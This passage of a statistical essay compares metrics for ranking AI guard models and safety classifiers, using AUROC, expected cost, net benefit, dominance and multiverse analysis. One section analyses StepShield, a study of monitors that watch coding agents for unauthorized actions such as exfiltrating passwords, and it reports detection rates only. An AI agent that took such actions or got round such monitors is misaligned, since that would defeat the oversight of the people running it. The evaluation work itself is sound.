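Dividing by q makes false alarms near the top of the list count for more, because q is small there. In the example, swapping the unsafe prompt at 0.58 or the one at 0.35 with the safe prompt just above it fixes one wrong pair and raises AUROC by 1 / 96, or 0.010. The swap at 0.58 raises the precision-recall area by (7/8 − 7/9) / 8 = 0.012, and the swap at 0.35 raises it by only (8/11 − 8/12) / 8 = 0.008.

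McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter rather than on how rare the positive class is. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the list will be used. They recommend AUROC when misses are the main worry, because the threshold will be low and mistakes at the top of the list won't affect what gets missed. They found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for rare classes. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

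Defenders of the claim argue that AUROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues reply that the level doesn't matter, because a comparison depends on which model scores higher. That is an adequate answer for ranking models, but the score can still mislead a buyer, who may well expect a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 to work.

Rarity also matters indirectly. When unsafe messages are very rare, most flags are false alarms even at a 1% false alarm rate, as in the earlier fraud example, so an operator will probably need a strict limit on that rate. Under a strict limit, the top of the list matters most, so the precision-recall area is the more relevant of the two areas, and recall at the limit itself is more relevant than either.

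The precision-recall area has another drawback when a test mixes groups. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises it most will be in the group with the higher prevalence. One condition is that scores are perfectly calibrated in the other group, which is rarely true of guard models. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the model with the larger precision-recall area lowered AUROC in the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Developers who use the precision-recall area to tune a safety classifier may favor languages or topics with a lot of unsafe content and neglect the others.

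### Hand's objection to AUROC, and the reply

Hand has a deeper objection, which applies even if the curves don't cross. He argues that AUROC measures each classifier with a different yardstick. Translated into safety terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad, c is 0.1.
2. Take an item with a calibrated score of s. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c, and letting it through has an expected cost of s × (1 − c). Flagging is cheaper when s is above c, so the best threshold is c.
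3. If nobody knows c in advance, an evaluator can average the lowest achievable cost over a range of plausible values.
4. AUROC is equivalent to such an average, with thresholds drawn from the classifier's own scores. Since the best threshold equals c, this also draws the costs from those scores.
5. Different classifiers have different scores, so AUROC assumes different costs for each.

Suppose 80% of one classifier's scores are 0.1, but only 20% of another's are. Comparing them by AUROC amounts to assuming an 80% probability that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm when evaluating the first classifier, but a 20% probability when evaluating the second. But how bad a miss is depends on the product and its users, not on the classifier.

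Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. By default, it gives most weight to values of c near 0.5. In his example with bank customers, one model has the higher AUROC (0.591 versus 0.567) and the other has the higher H (0.038 versus 0.035). Both models are barely better than chance and the gaps are small, so the example shows that the two measures can rank models in opposite orders, but not that such reversals are common or large.

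Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Suppose instead that someone picks a test item at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that every value of c is equally likely. The average loss is then

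2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2

The formula is the same for every classifier, so AUROC is a fair way to compare them. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the loss is 0.25 for a perfect ranking and 0.50 for a random one. A perfect ranking still has a loss because most randomly chosen thresholds are bad.

In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept this derivation as correct but find the assumption unrealistic. Someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would never choose a threshold that flags 90% of the population, yet AUROC gives that threshold as much weight as any other. They had conceded in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2013) that AUROC is coherent for screening, where a fixed share of cases gets a closer look, but they doubted that all shares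 are ever equally likely.

The reply does answer the charge that AUROC is incoherent, but it does so by describing a user who sets thresholds blindly. Flach and colleagues point out that Hand's measure is also partly arbitrary, because someone has to choose the distribution of costs. The newer default that Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend centers this distribution on c equal to the prevalence. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are unsafe, that treats a miss as roughly 13 times as bad as a false alarm (0.93 / 0.07), simply because of the dataset's mix of prompts.

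An operator with a firm limit can avoid most of this dispute. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) considers a team that can review exactly K flagged items. With P unsafe items in the test, of which the classifier flags TP, there are K − TP false alarms and P − TP misses. The total cost is

c × (K − TP) + (1 − c) × (P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

Only TP varies between classifiers, so the one that catches the most unsafe items has the lowest loss for any value of c. The same holds at a fixed false alarm rate, because all classifiers then raise the same number of false alarms and differ only in misses.

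### What a 1% limit requires

A model that outputs only a label has one operating point instead of a curve, or two points if it has two modes. In the comparison of 14 guard models, Qwen Guard had a false alarm rate of 46% in strict mode and 6.9% in loose mode, and neither result shows its recall at a 1% false alarm rate. An operator could reach 1% by randomly ignoring about six in seven loose-mode flags, but recall would drop from 47% to about 7%. If the model provides raw scores, the operator could almost certainly use them to make a better choice of which flags to drop.

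The test also needs enough safe items. With 200 of them, a 1% limit allows two false alarms. If a classifier raises exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for its true false alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 3.6% (Wilson's method). For classifier J in the example with crossing curves, recall is 6% at the lower end of that interval and 40% at the upper end. With 10,000 safe items and 100 false alarms, the interval narrows to 0.8–1.2%.

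One of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets has only 40 safe prompts, so a single false alarm would exceed the 1% limit. Their "recall at 1%" on that set is therefore recall with no false alarms, and zero in 40 is compatible with a true false alarm rate as high as 9%. They also read recall off each test set's own ROC curve, which in effect chooses a new threshold for every test set.

Tehabsim and colleagues show that a threshold set on one kind of prompt can produce many more false alarms on another. In a separate experiment, they set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate using 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. They calculate that a sample of 200 could by chance produce a rate of up to about 9%, so the small sample doesn't explain the whole gap. When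 they set the threshold using equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false alarm rate was lower, which suggests that the kind of prompt is the main cause.

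## Prevalence in use and the cost of errors

A limit on false alarms suits an operator whose moderators can review only so many messages a day. An operator with enough review capacity can instead weight each kind of error by how serious it is and add up the weighted errors. The total depends on how common unsafe messages are in the product, and that rate may be very different in the test set.

### Expected cost

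Let π be the prevalence in real traffic and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, so that λ = 10 means one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. The expected cost per message is

R = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

The unit is one false alarm. If R is 0.12, then 1,000 messages do as much damage on average as 120 false alarms.

In the 20-prompt example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm rate of 16.7% and a miss rate of 12.5%, while 0.7 gives 0% and 25%. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At the test set's prevalence of 40%, the lower threshold has a weighted error of 0.60 × 0.167 + 0.40 × 10 × 0.125 = 0.60, and the higher one has 1.00. If only 5% of real messages are unsafe, the weighted errors are 0.22 and 0.125, so the higher threshold becomes the better choice.

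For any two classifiers, let A be the one with fewer misses and B the one with fewer false alarms. A is cheaper if

λ × π / (1 − π) > (A's false alarm rate − B's) / (B's miss rate − A's)

The right side comes from the test results and the left side from the setting where the classifier is used. Prevalence and cost affect the ranking only through the value of the left side, so a prevalence of 1% with λ = 99 gives the same ranking as 50% with λ = 1.

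A ranking by R therefore applies to one use. Two operators with different uses can rightly choose different classifiers from the same test results, and neither classifier is better in general.

### Safety-Flag: the order changes with the column

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applies this formula to seven published safety benchmarks, using 198 to 200 items from each. The benchmarks are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen (statements about social groups), Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions) and ToxiChat (Reddit conversations, not to be confused with ToxicChat). About half the items from each are unsafe.

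Hu tested six general-purpose open models, four dedicated guards and three reference models. The general-purpose models chose between two options, "flag" and "do not flag", and stated their confidence. These are their results, in order of macro F1, with one unranked model at the bottom:

| Model | Macro F1 | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.168 |
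| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.368 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 0.863 | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.126 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Qwen2.5-32B is a general chat model, not a version of Qwen Guard. Hu left it out of the ranking because it ran only once and at different numerical precision on different benchmarks.

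Among the five ranked models, OLMo ranks first on calibration and false alarms, fourth on F1 and last on misses. Llama ranks last on everything except misses, where it ranks second because it flags nearly all the unsafe items, though it also flags 85% of the safe ones. OLMo's good calibration doesn't make up for missing more than half the unsafe items. Hu also shows that rescaling each model's confidence cuts its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any label, so both error rates and R stay the same.

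### The cheapest model, and the option of having none

Hu maps the cheapest model for five prevalences and three values of λ:

| | π = 1% | π = 5% | π = 10% | π = 25% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| λ = 5 | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| λ = 10 | OLMo | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Gemma |

At a prevalence of 5% and λ = 1, the costs recomputed from the error rates are:

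- OLMo: 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.120
- Qwen 32B: 0.95 × 0.186 + 0.05 × 0.087 = 0.181

OLMo is a third cheaper than the model with the highest F1 of the six. With λ still at 1, the two tie where π / (1 − π) = (0.186 − 0.098) / (0.541 − 0.087) = 0.194, which is a prevalence of about 16%. (The smaller Qwen model is cheaper than both at that point, but only by about 0.001.)

But a program that flags nothing has no false alarms and misses everything, so it costs π × λ, or 0.05 here. That is less than half of OLMo's cost. The map has no such baseline, and adding it changes the conclusions a good deal. This table gives R for two of these programs and three of the models:

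| | π = 5%, λ = 1 | π = 5%, λ = 10 | π = 50%, λ = 1 | π = 50%, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | **0.050** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.000 |
| OLMo | 0.120 | 0.364 | 0.320 | 2.754 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.181 | **0.220** | **0.137** | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 0.262 | 0.296 | 0.174 | 0.511 |
| Flag everything | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

Flagging nothing beats OLMo in all five cells where OLMo is the best model. This would hold for any values of λ and π, because OLMo beats Qwen 32B only when λ × π / (1 − π) is below 0.194, and flagging nothing beats OLMo whenever that number is below 0.098 / 0.459 = 0.214. Flagging everything beats Gemma in the one cell where Gemma is the best model, scoring 0.500 to Gemma's 0.511 (lower is better). Qwen 32B therefore remains the best choice in nine of the 15 cells, and in the other six, flagging nothing or flagging everything beats every model.

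A classifier beats flagging nothing if the unsafe messages it catches, each weighted by λ, outweigh its false alarms. This requires its precision in real use to be above 1 / (1 + λ). When λ is 1, more than half of its flags must be right. In 1,000 messages with 50 unsafe ones, OLMo would catch 23 and wrongly flag 93, a precision of 20%.

None of the 13 models passes at 5% prevalence and λ = 1, but the dedicated guards come closest. Averaged over six benchmarks, excluding Ethics, ShieldGemma 9B has a false alarm rate of 3.8% and a miss rate of 50.2%, for a cost of 0.061. Llama Guard 3 has rates of 4.8% and 34.5%, for a cost of 0.063. Hu's map evidently leaves out the guards, because Llama Guard has lower rates of both errors than OLMo on these benchmarks. Llama Guard would also replace Qwen in at least one cell of the map, because at 5% prevalence and λ = 5 its cost is 0.132, compared with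 0.213 for Qwen 32B on the same benchmarks.

A product with 5% unsafe messages may still benefit from a classifier, even if flagging nothing scores better under this formula. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but most operators consider a miss worse. It also assumes that error rates carry over from the test to the product. Some of these benchmarks contain safe items chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary messages would probably set off fewer false alarms. Any classifier flags nothing at its highest threshold, so one that loses to this baseline may only need a higher threshold for that use.

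OLMo's and Gemma's places on the map are also uncertain because their error rates can depend on which letter stands for "flag". Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" for four models on three benchmarks. On Ethics, the swap raised OLMo's false alarm rate from 3% to 73% and cut its miss rate from 80% to 2%. The balance between the two errors reversed in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all of them with OLMo or Gemma. Hu didn't run this test on Qwen 32B, so it is unknown whether its rates would have changed less.

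### Precision when unsafe items are rare

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) give a second example of how a balanced test can mislead in *StepShield*. They tested monitors that watch coding agents for unauthorized actions, such as copying passwords to an outside server. One monitor is a language model with a safety prompt, and another matches the agent's actions against 847 fixed patterns. The main test had 108 runs in which the agent took unauthorized actions and 108 in which it didn't. The last row and the precision figures for the balanced test are calculated from the published rates.

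| | Language model | Fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| False alarm rate | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| Precision, 50% rogue | 94% | 53% |
| Precision, 8.1% rogue | 60% | 9% |
| Precision, 0.1% rogue | 1.7% | 0.1% |

At 8.1% prevalence, the language model's precision is 0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) = 0.60. By the precision test above, it beats having no monitor if a missed rogue run is at least two thirds as bad as a false alarm. The pattern matcher does so only if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

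The 8.1% rate that Felicia and colleagues call realistic is only the share of rogue runs in their own larger collection. They chose it to be lower than the failure rates in several other studies, some of which set out to provoke failures. At a company whose agents go rogue once in 1,000 runs, about 59 of every 60 alerts would be false, even with the better monitor.

The false alarm rates are also uncertain. The language model's 5.6% is six runs out of 108, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6% (Wilson's method), so its precision at 8.1% prevalence could be anything from 42% to 77%. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the order reverses, and the language model has the higher false alarm rate, at 36.4% compared with 18.6% for the patterns. The language model's recall on that set is only 62%, so its precision at 8.1% prevalence would be 13%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller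 set because the larger one shares templates with the runs used to develop the patterns. That explains why the patterns do better on the larger set, but not why the language model does so much worse.

### The costs behind a threshold

As in Hand's argument about AUROC, the costs determine the best threshold for calibrated scores, which is 1 / (1 + λ).

This works only if the scores are calibrated on real traffic. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages, and it gives a message a score of 0.95. In the test set, the odds that the message is unsafe are 19 to 1. If only 5% of real messages are unsafe, and each kind of message otherwise looks the same as before, those odds fall by a factor of 19, to even. An operator who wanted to flag every message more likely to be unsafe than safe would then need a threshold of 0.95 instead of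 0.5.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, connect common metrics to the way a user sets the threshold. An earlier version, *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), compares two models on one dataset. Model A has the higher AUROC, 0.79 to 0.67. Model B has the better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a score and the truth (1 or 0), at 0.24 to 0.33, where lower is better. The table gives each model's expected loss when every ratio of costs is equally likely:

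| How the user sets the threshold | Loss of A | Loss of B | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| From the costs, trusting the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| From the costs, by flagging a matching share of items | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUROC |

Under the third method, a user who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm flags the top 90% of items, whatever their scores. Model A ranks items well, but its scores are poor estimates of probability, so it performs worse than B when the user relies on the scores and better when the user relies only on the order.

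The assumption that every cost ratio is equally likely is strange for safety, because it puts half the weight on cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proposes a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. A range of 5% to 20%, for example, covers users who think a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

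### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whom to treat, and medical researchers have a standard measure for it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define net benefit in a way that amounts to

net benefit = π × recall − (1 − π) × false alarm rate / λ

Net benefit equals π − R / λ, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost. Its advantage is that flagging nothing always scores zero, so a negative score means the classifier is worse than flagging nothing. At 5% prevalence and λ = 1, OLMo's net benefit is 0.050 − 0.120 = −0.070 and Qwen 32B's is −0.131.

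Vickers and colleagues set λ from the maximum number of biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten accepts nine unnecessary ones, so λ is 9. In their invented study, 10% of men have such a cancer, and a test catches 40% of the cancers with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its net benefit is 0.10 × 0.40 − 0.90 × 0.10 / 9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 / 9 = 0. Vickers and colleagues insist that a test must beat both treating everyone and treating no one before doctors use it.

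*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave risk thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%, so their values of λ ran from 19 down to 1.5. At the usual threshold of 10%, the model found 414 of the cancers and raised 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 414 / 894 − (164 / 894) / 9 = 0.443. Advanced surgery for everyone would have scored 0.428. The model had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone or for no one across the clinicians' whole range, so they could agree to use it even if they disagreed about λ.

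The same evaluation also gives reasons to be wary of ranking by F1. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures on whether correct probabilities get the best expected score, and on whether the measure either leaves out the costs of errors or handles them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail on both counts. When the researchers corrected the tumor model, which had underestimated risk, its accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse, but its net benefit did not.

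### Nobody knows λ

One objection is that λ is a guess. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, states that the gains and losses in the formula are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The problem is worse for safety classifiers. A doctor can at least describe what happens to a patient after a missed tumor, but when a guard lets a harmful request through, the chatbot may refuse it anyway, the user may have been joking, or someone may get hurt.

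The usual reply is that λ still affects the decision when the report leaves it out. Ranking by accuracy sets λ to 1, ranking by recall alone makes it infinite, and ranking by F1 lets it vary with each classifier's score. *A Consequentialist Critique* used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. It is unlikely that most of the researchers who used accuracy had considered the costs and found them equal. Vickers and colleagues add that someone who can't say whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use a prediction.

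I find no good answer to this reply from defenders of F1 or accuracy.

However, it shows only that a stated guess is better than a hidden one, and the operator still has to make the guess.

An operator can often choose a classifier knowing only a range for λ, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 5%, Qwen 32B has the lowest expected loss of Hu's six general-purpose models, and beats both simple policies, for any λ from about 4 to more than 100. An operator who is sure only that λ is between 10 and 50 can therefore choose among those six without an exact value. If the best model changes within the range, Vickers and colleagues would call the benefit unproven, or limit the recommendation to users with particular preferences.

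Prevalence deserves as much care as λ, since doubling either has nearly the same effect when unsafe messages are rare. Unlike λ, it can be measured, by labeling a random sample of real messages. The sample has to be large, because finding 10 unsafe messages in 1,000 is compatible with a true prevalence from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Ranges help least with rare, catastrophic harms. An insult and instructions for a biological weapon need different values of λ, so an operator would have to calculate π × λ × miss rate for each kind of harm and add the results. Suppose 4% of messages are harassment, with λ = 2, and one in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon. If λ for the weapon is 1,000, a given miss rate on those requests adds an eighth as much to the total cost as the same miss rate on harassment. If λ is a million, it adds 125 times as much. Reasonable people could choose either value,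 and that choice may determine which classifier the operator picks.

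## When a ranking survives every reasonable choice

One classifier dominates another if it has no more misses and no more false alarms in any group, and fewer of at least one kind in at least one group. The other classifier then can't rank ahead, however operators weight the groups or the two kinds of error. Operators who disagree about how bad a miss is can therefore still agree on which classifier to use.

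### Why dominance settles the order

Suppose A dominates B and both label the same items.

1. The number of unsafe items in a group is fixed, so having no more misses means that A has at least as many true positives. Likewise, having no more false alarms means at least as many true negatives.
2. Accuracy is (TP + TN) / n and recall is TP / u. The denominators are the same for both classifiers, so A scores at least as high on each.
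3. F1 equals 1 / (1 + (FP + FN) / (2 × TP)). A has no more errors and no fewer true positives, so the inner fraction is no larger and F1 is no lower. If B catches nothing, its F1 is zero and A can't score lower.
4. A group average adds up the group scores, each multiplied by its weight. None of these terms is lower for A, whatever the weights.
5. A pooled score uses counts summed over groups. The inequalities in step 1 also hold for the sums, so steps 2 and 3 apply again.

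The same reasoning applies to precision, balanced accuracy and expected cost at any prevalence. A higher F1 in every group is not enough for it to apply. In the earlier example, the classifier with the higher F1 in every group had a lower pooled F1, and it raised 80 false alarms in one group where the other classifier raised none.

Higher precision and higher recall together don't guarantee dominance either. Suppose B catches 50 of 100 unsafe items with 10 false alarms, and A catches 90 with 15. A has higher recall, higher precision (86% to 83%) and therefore higher F1. But A catches 40 more unsafe items at the expense of 5 more false alarms, so someone who thinks a false alarm is more than eight times as bad as a miss should pick B. Piérard and colleagues point out that comparing error rates and comparing precision and recall can lead to different verdicts on the same results.

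If neither classifier dominates the other, some weights or error penalties can reverse their order. If A misses more than B in one group, an evaluator who puts enough weight on that group's misses will prefer B. Being undominated is only weak evidence that a classifier is good. A program that flags everything never misses, so no classifier with any misses can dominate it.

Dominance also depends on how the items are grouped. A could dominate B on every dataset and still miss more items than B in one harm category. The result holds for every possible grouping only if B misclassifies every item that A misclassifies.

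### The undominated models in Safety-Flag

Of the nine models in Safety-Flag that aren't dedicated guards, only four are undominated on Hu's overall error rates. The table adds the two simple programs and uses the published rates to show which values of k give each option the lowest expected cost. Here k is λ × π / (1 − π), which combines prevalence and the cost of a miss, as in the earlier comparison of expected costs.

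| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cheapest when k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1 | below 0.08 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.057 | 0.249 | 0.08 to 0.73 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.83 to 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 7.2 to 9.7 |
| Flag everything | 1 | 0 | above 9.7 |

The boundaries follow from the earlier cost comparison. For example, the boundary between the two OpenAI models is (0.097 − 0.057) / (0.249 − 0.194) = 0.73.

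OLMo, with error rates of 0.098 and 0.541, has the lowest expected loss of any model in five of the 15 cells of Hu's map. But gpt-4.1-mini has lower rates of both errors, so its expected loss is lower than OLMo's at any prevalence and any weighting of the two errors. OLMo wins at low prevalence only because the map leaves out the API models. With every option in the table included, gpt-4.1-mini is best in six cells, Qwen2.5-32B in five, flagging nothing in three and flagging everything in one. An operator who can't send users' messages to an outside company has a good reason to exclude the API models, but other readers of the map could easily be misled.

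A model that dominates another on overall rates may not dominate it in every benchmark. Among the six open models, Gemma dominates Mistral and Llama overall, and Qwen2.5-32B dominates Mistral, but none of these three results holds in all seven benchmarks. On BeaverTails, Mistral flags 22% of safe items, compared with 36% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen. On Ethics, Gemma misses 6% of unsafe items, while Llama misses none, but only because it flags every item.

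Dominance in every group is hard to achieve when groups are small. On ToxiGen, Gemma misses 2% of unsafe items and Llama 1%, a difference of about one item, but that alone would rule out Gemma dominating Llama. Hu's paper doesn't break down the API models' errors by benchmark, so their dominance over OLMo is also only an overall result. Anyone could use the released item-level labels to check whether it holds on each benchmark.

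### The weight at which two classifiers tie

When neither classifier dominates, a reader can still work out how far the weights have to move before the order changes. Suppose A leads by a points in one group, B leads by b points in the other, and the first group has weight w. They tie when w × a = (1 − w) × b, which gives

w = b / (a + b)

In the RTP-LX results of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, NemoGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by 15.4 points on the ten named languages and trails it by 10.3 on the other 30. The two therefore tie when the weight on the named languages, w, is 10.3 / (15.4 + 10.3) = 40%, well above the 25% in the published average. WildGuard passes Llama Guard 3 when w reaches 36% and stays ahead of NemoGuard until about 80%.

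The tie point also depends on which weights change together. NemoGuard leads by 45.4 points in English and trails by an average of 5.1 across the other 39 languages. If only English gains weight and the other languages share the rest equally, NemoGuard ties when English has 5.1 / (45.4 + 5.1) = 10% of the weight, up from the published 2.5%. These are weights on F1 scores, so they correspond only roughly to shares of traffic.

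Some leads are far more fragile. ShieldGemma 9B's lead over Llama Guard 3 1B on the GuardBench leaderboard disappears if the weight on English responses rises from 16.7% to just over 17.0%. No buyer can know their weights that precisely, so the two models are effectively tied.

### Scoring every defensible combination

A tie weight deals with one choice at a time, while a multiverse analysis varies several together. The evaluator lists the defensible options for each choice, scores every combination, and reports how often each classifier leads. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts this method to machine learning. The paper distinguishes it from specification curve analysis, a related social-science method that plots all the results as one curve to show whether a finding is robust. A multiverse analysis can also identify which decisions change the result. The number of combinations grows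 quickly as choices are added, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed 960 to reanalyze one text-classification study.

Hu's error rates by benchmark are enough for a small example with the six open models. It varies three choices:

- **Benchmarks:** all seven, or six without Ethics, which Hu excludes when testing dedicated guards.
- **Combination rule:** the mean cost over benchmarks, or the cost in the worst benchmark.
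- **Cost:** the false alarm rate plus k times the miss rate, with k at 1/4, 1 or 4.

These are the cheapest models in the resulting 12 combinations:

| | k = 1/4 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of seven | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| Mean of six | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B |
| Worst of seven | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Gemma |
| Worst of six | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | Gemma |

Qwen 32B leads in nine of the 12 cells. Dropping Ethics changes the leader only once, and by a small margin (0.213 to 0.223). Gemma leads when misses count heavily and models are ranked by their worst benchmark. Both models do worst on BeaverTails, where Gemma's weighted error is 0.36 + 4 × 0.13 = 0.88 and Qwen 32B's is 0.30 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.02. Flagging nothing gives a weighted error of k on every benchmark, so it would win both worst-benchmark cells at k = 1/4 and leave Qwen 32B with seven wins.

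Qwen 32B's share of nine out of 12 depends on which options the evaluator included, so it isn't a 75% probability that the model is best. An evaluator can raise a model's share by adding near-copies of an option that favors it, much as adding near-copies of a dataset can raise a model's score on a leaderboard. This can also happen by accident. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites an analysis of 138 competitions, in three of which the organizers had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings.

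Fixing the list of options before seeing results makes such padding harder. Gringras (2026) registered a plan in advance for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of how surrounding software affects the measured safety of chat models. The plan lists 29 choices open to the researcher. The main analysis varies three of them in 18 combinations, and an exploratory analysis varies nine in 384. Covering all 29 with only two options each would take 2²⁹ combinations, or about 537 million.

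A multiverse analysis can only test the choices it includes. The three main choices don't include how to score refusals, but detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a language model as judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Weights can take any value, so evaluators often sample them at random. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, then reranked them for six kinds of user and with 10,000 random sets of weights. Reranking changed the order of models within broad tiers but not the tiers themselves. Evaluators who get this result should probably publish tiers.

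*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) keeps the usual mean as an option for the headline score. It adds two indicators for each model, showing whether the model's rank holds when the datasets change and when the ranking rule changes. This seems like a reasonable compromise for readers who want a single number.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) uses the full set of combinations to choose a single evaluation setup. It rates each setup on three measures, converts the ratings to percentile ranks and averages them. But averaging percentile ranks has the same weakness as win rates, because adding another setup can change the order of two existing ones.

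### Rankings that held and rankings that reversed

Changing how scores are averaged sometimes makes little difference to the ranking. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares 40 models of DNA on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Two categories contain 52 of the tasks, so they have 52% of the weight in an average over tasks but 15% (2 / 13) in an average over categories. Yet the rankings from the two averages have a Spearman correlation of 0.988, where 1 means an identical order. Both have the same top five models, with two of them swapped.

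This agreement arises because most models' strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel out, even though the most successful model wins only 20 of the 100 tasks. Average scores shift by only 0.009 on average. The largest shift, 0.044, is for a model trained only on microbes such as bacteria, and its performance varies widely across categories. Guard models that are strong in only a few languages are sensitive to weights for the same reason.

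Two rankings with a correlation of 0.988 can also differ enough to matter on a leaderboard. With 40 models, the formula for Spearman's correlation gives a typical (root-mean-square) shift of nearly two places. Another choice had a larger effect in the same study. When the models learned from only about ten labeled examples per task, the best model changed in eight of the 13 categories.

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) found an almost complete reversal when they compared ways to predict monthly sales at an online marketplace for technicians. Their company's method takes sales from the same month last year and adjusts them for recent momentum. The table shows its rank for the whole market and for individual customers, and the last row shows a similar method on public data from Walmart.

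| | Total | Individual series |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Same 19 methods, same eight dates | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |
| Methods significantly better, full comparison | 0 | 19 |
| Walmart sales | 1st of 7 | 7th of 7 |

The second row rules out the different sets of methods and dates as the explanation. Weighting customers by their sales moves the company's method only from 23rd to 20th, so equal weighting isn't the main cause either. Islam and Mohammed attribute the reversal to swings in individual customers' spending, which largely cancel out in the total and leave a smooth series that almost any method can predict. On tourism data, where the individual series are already smooth, only one of six rivals was significantly better than the simple method.

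The comparison with safety classifiers is imperfect because forecasts that are too high and too low can offset each other when added up, while pooling a classifier's errors removes none of them. A closer parallel is a platform that uses a classifier to estimate how much unsafe content it has. In the 20-prompt example, the classifier flags nine prompts when eight are unsafe, so its count is off by only one even though three of its labels are wrong. A classifier could therefore be excellent at estimating the amount of unsafe content but poor at deciding which messages to block.

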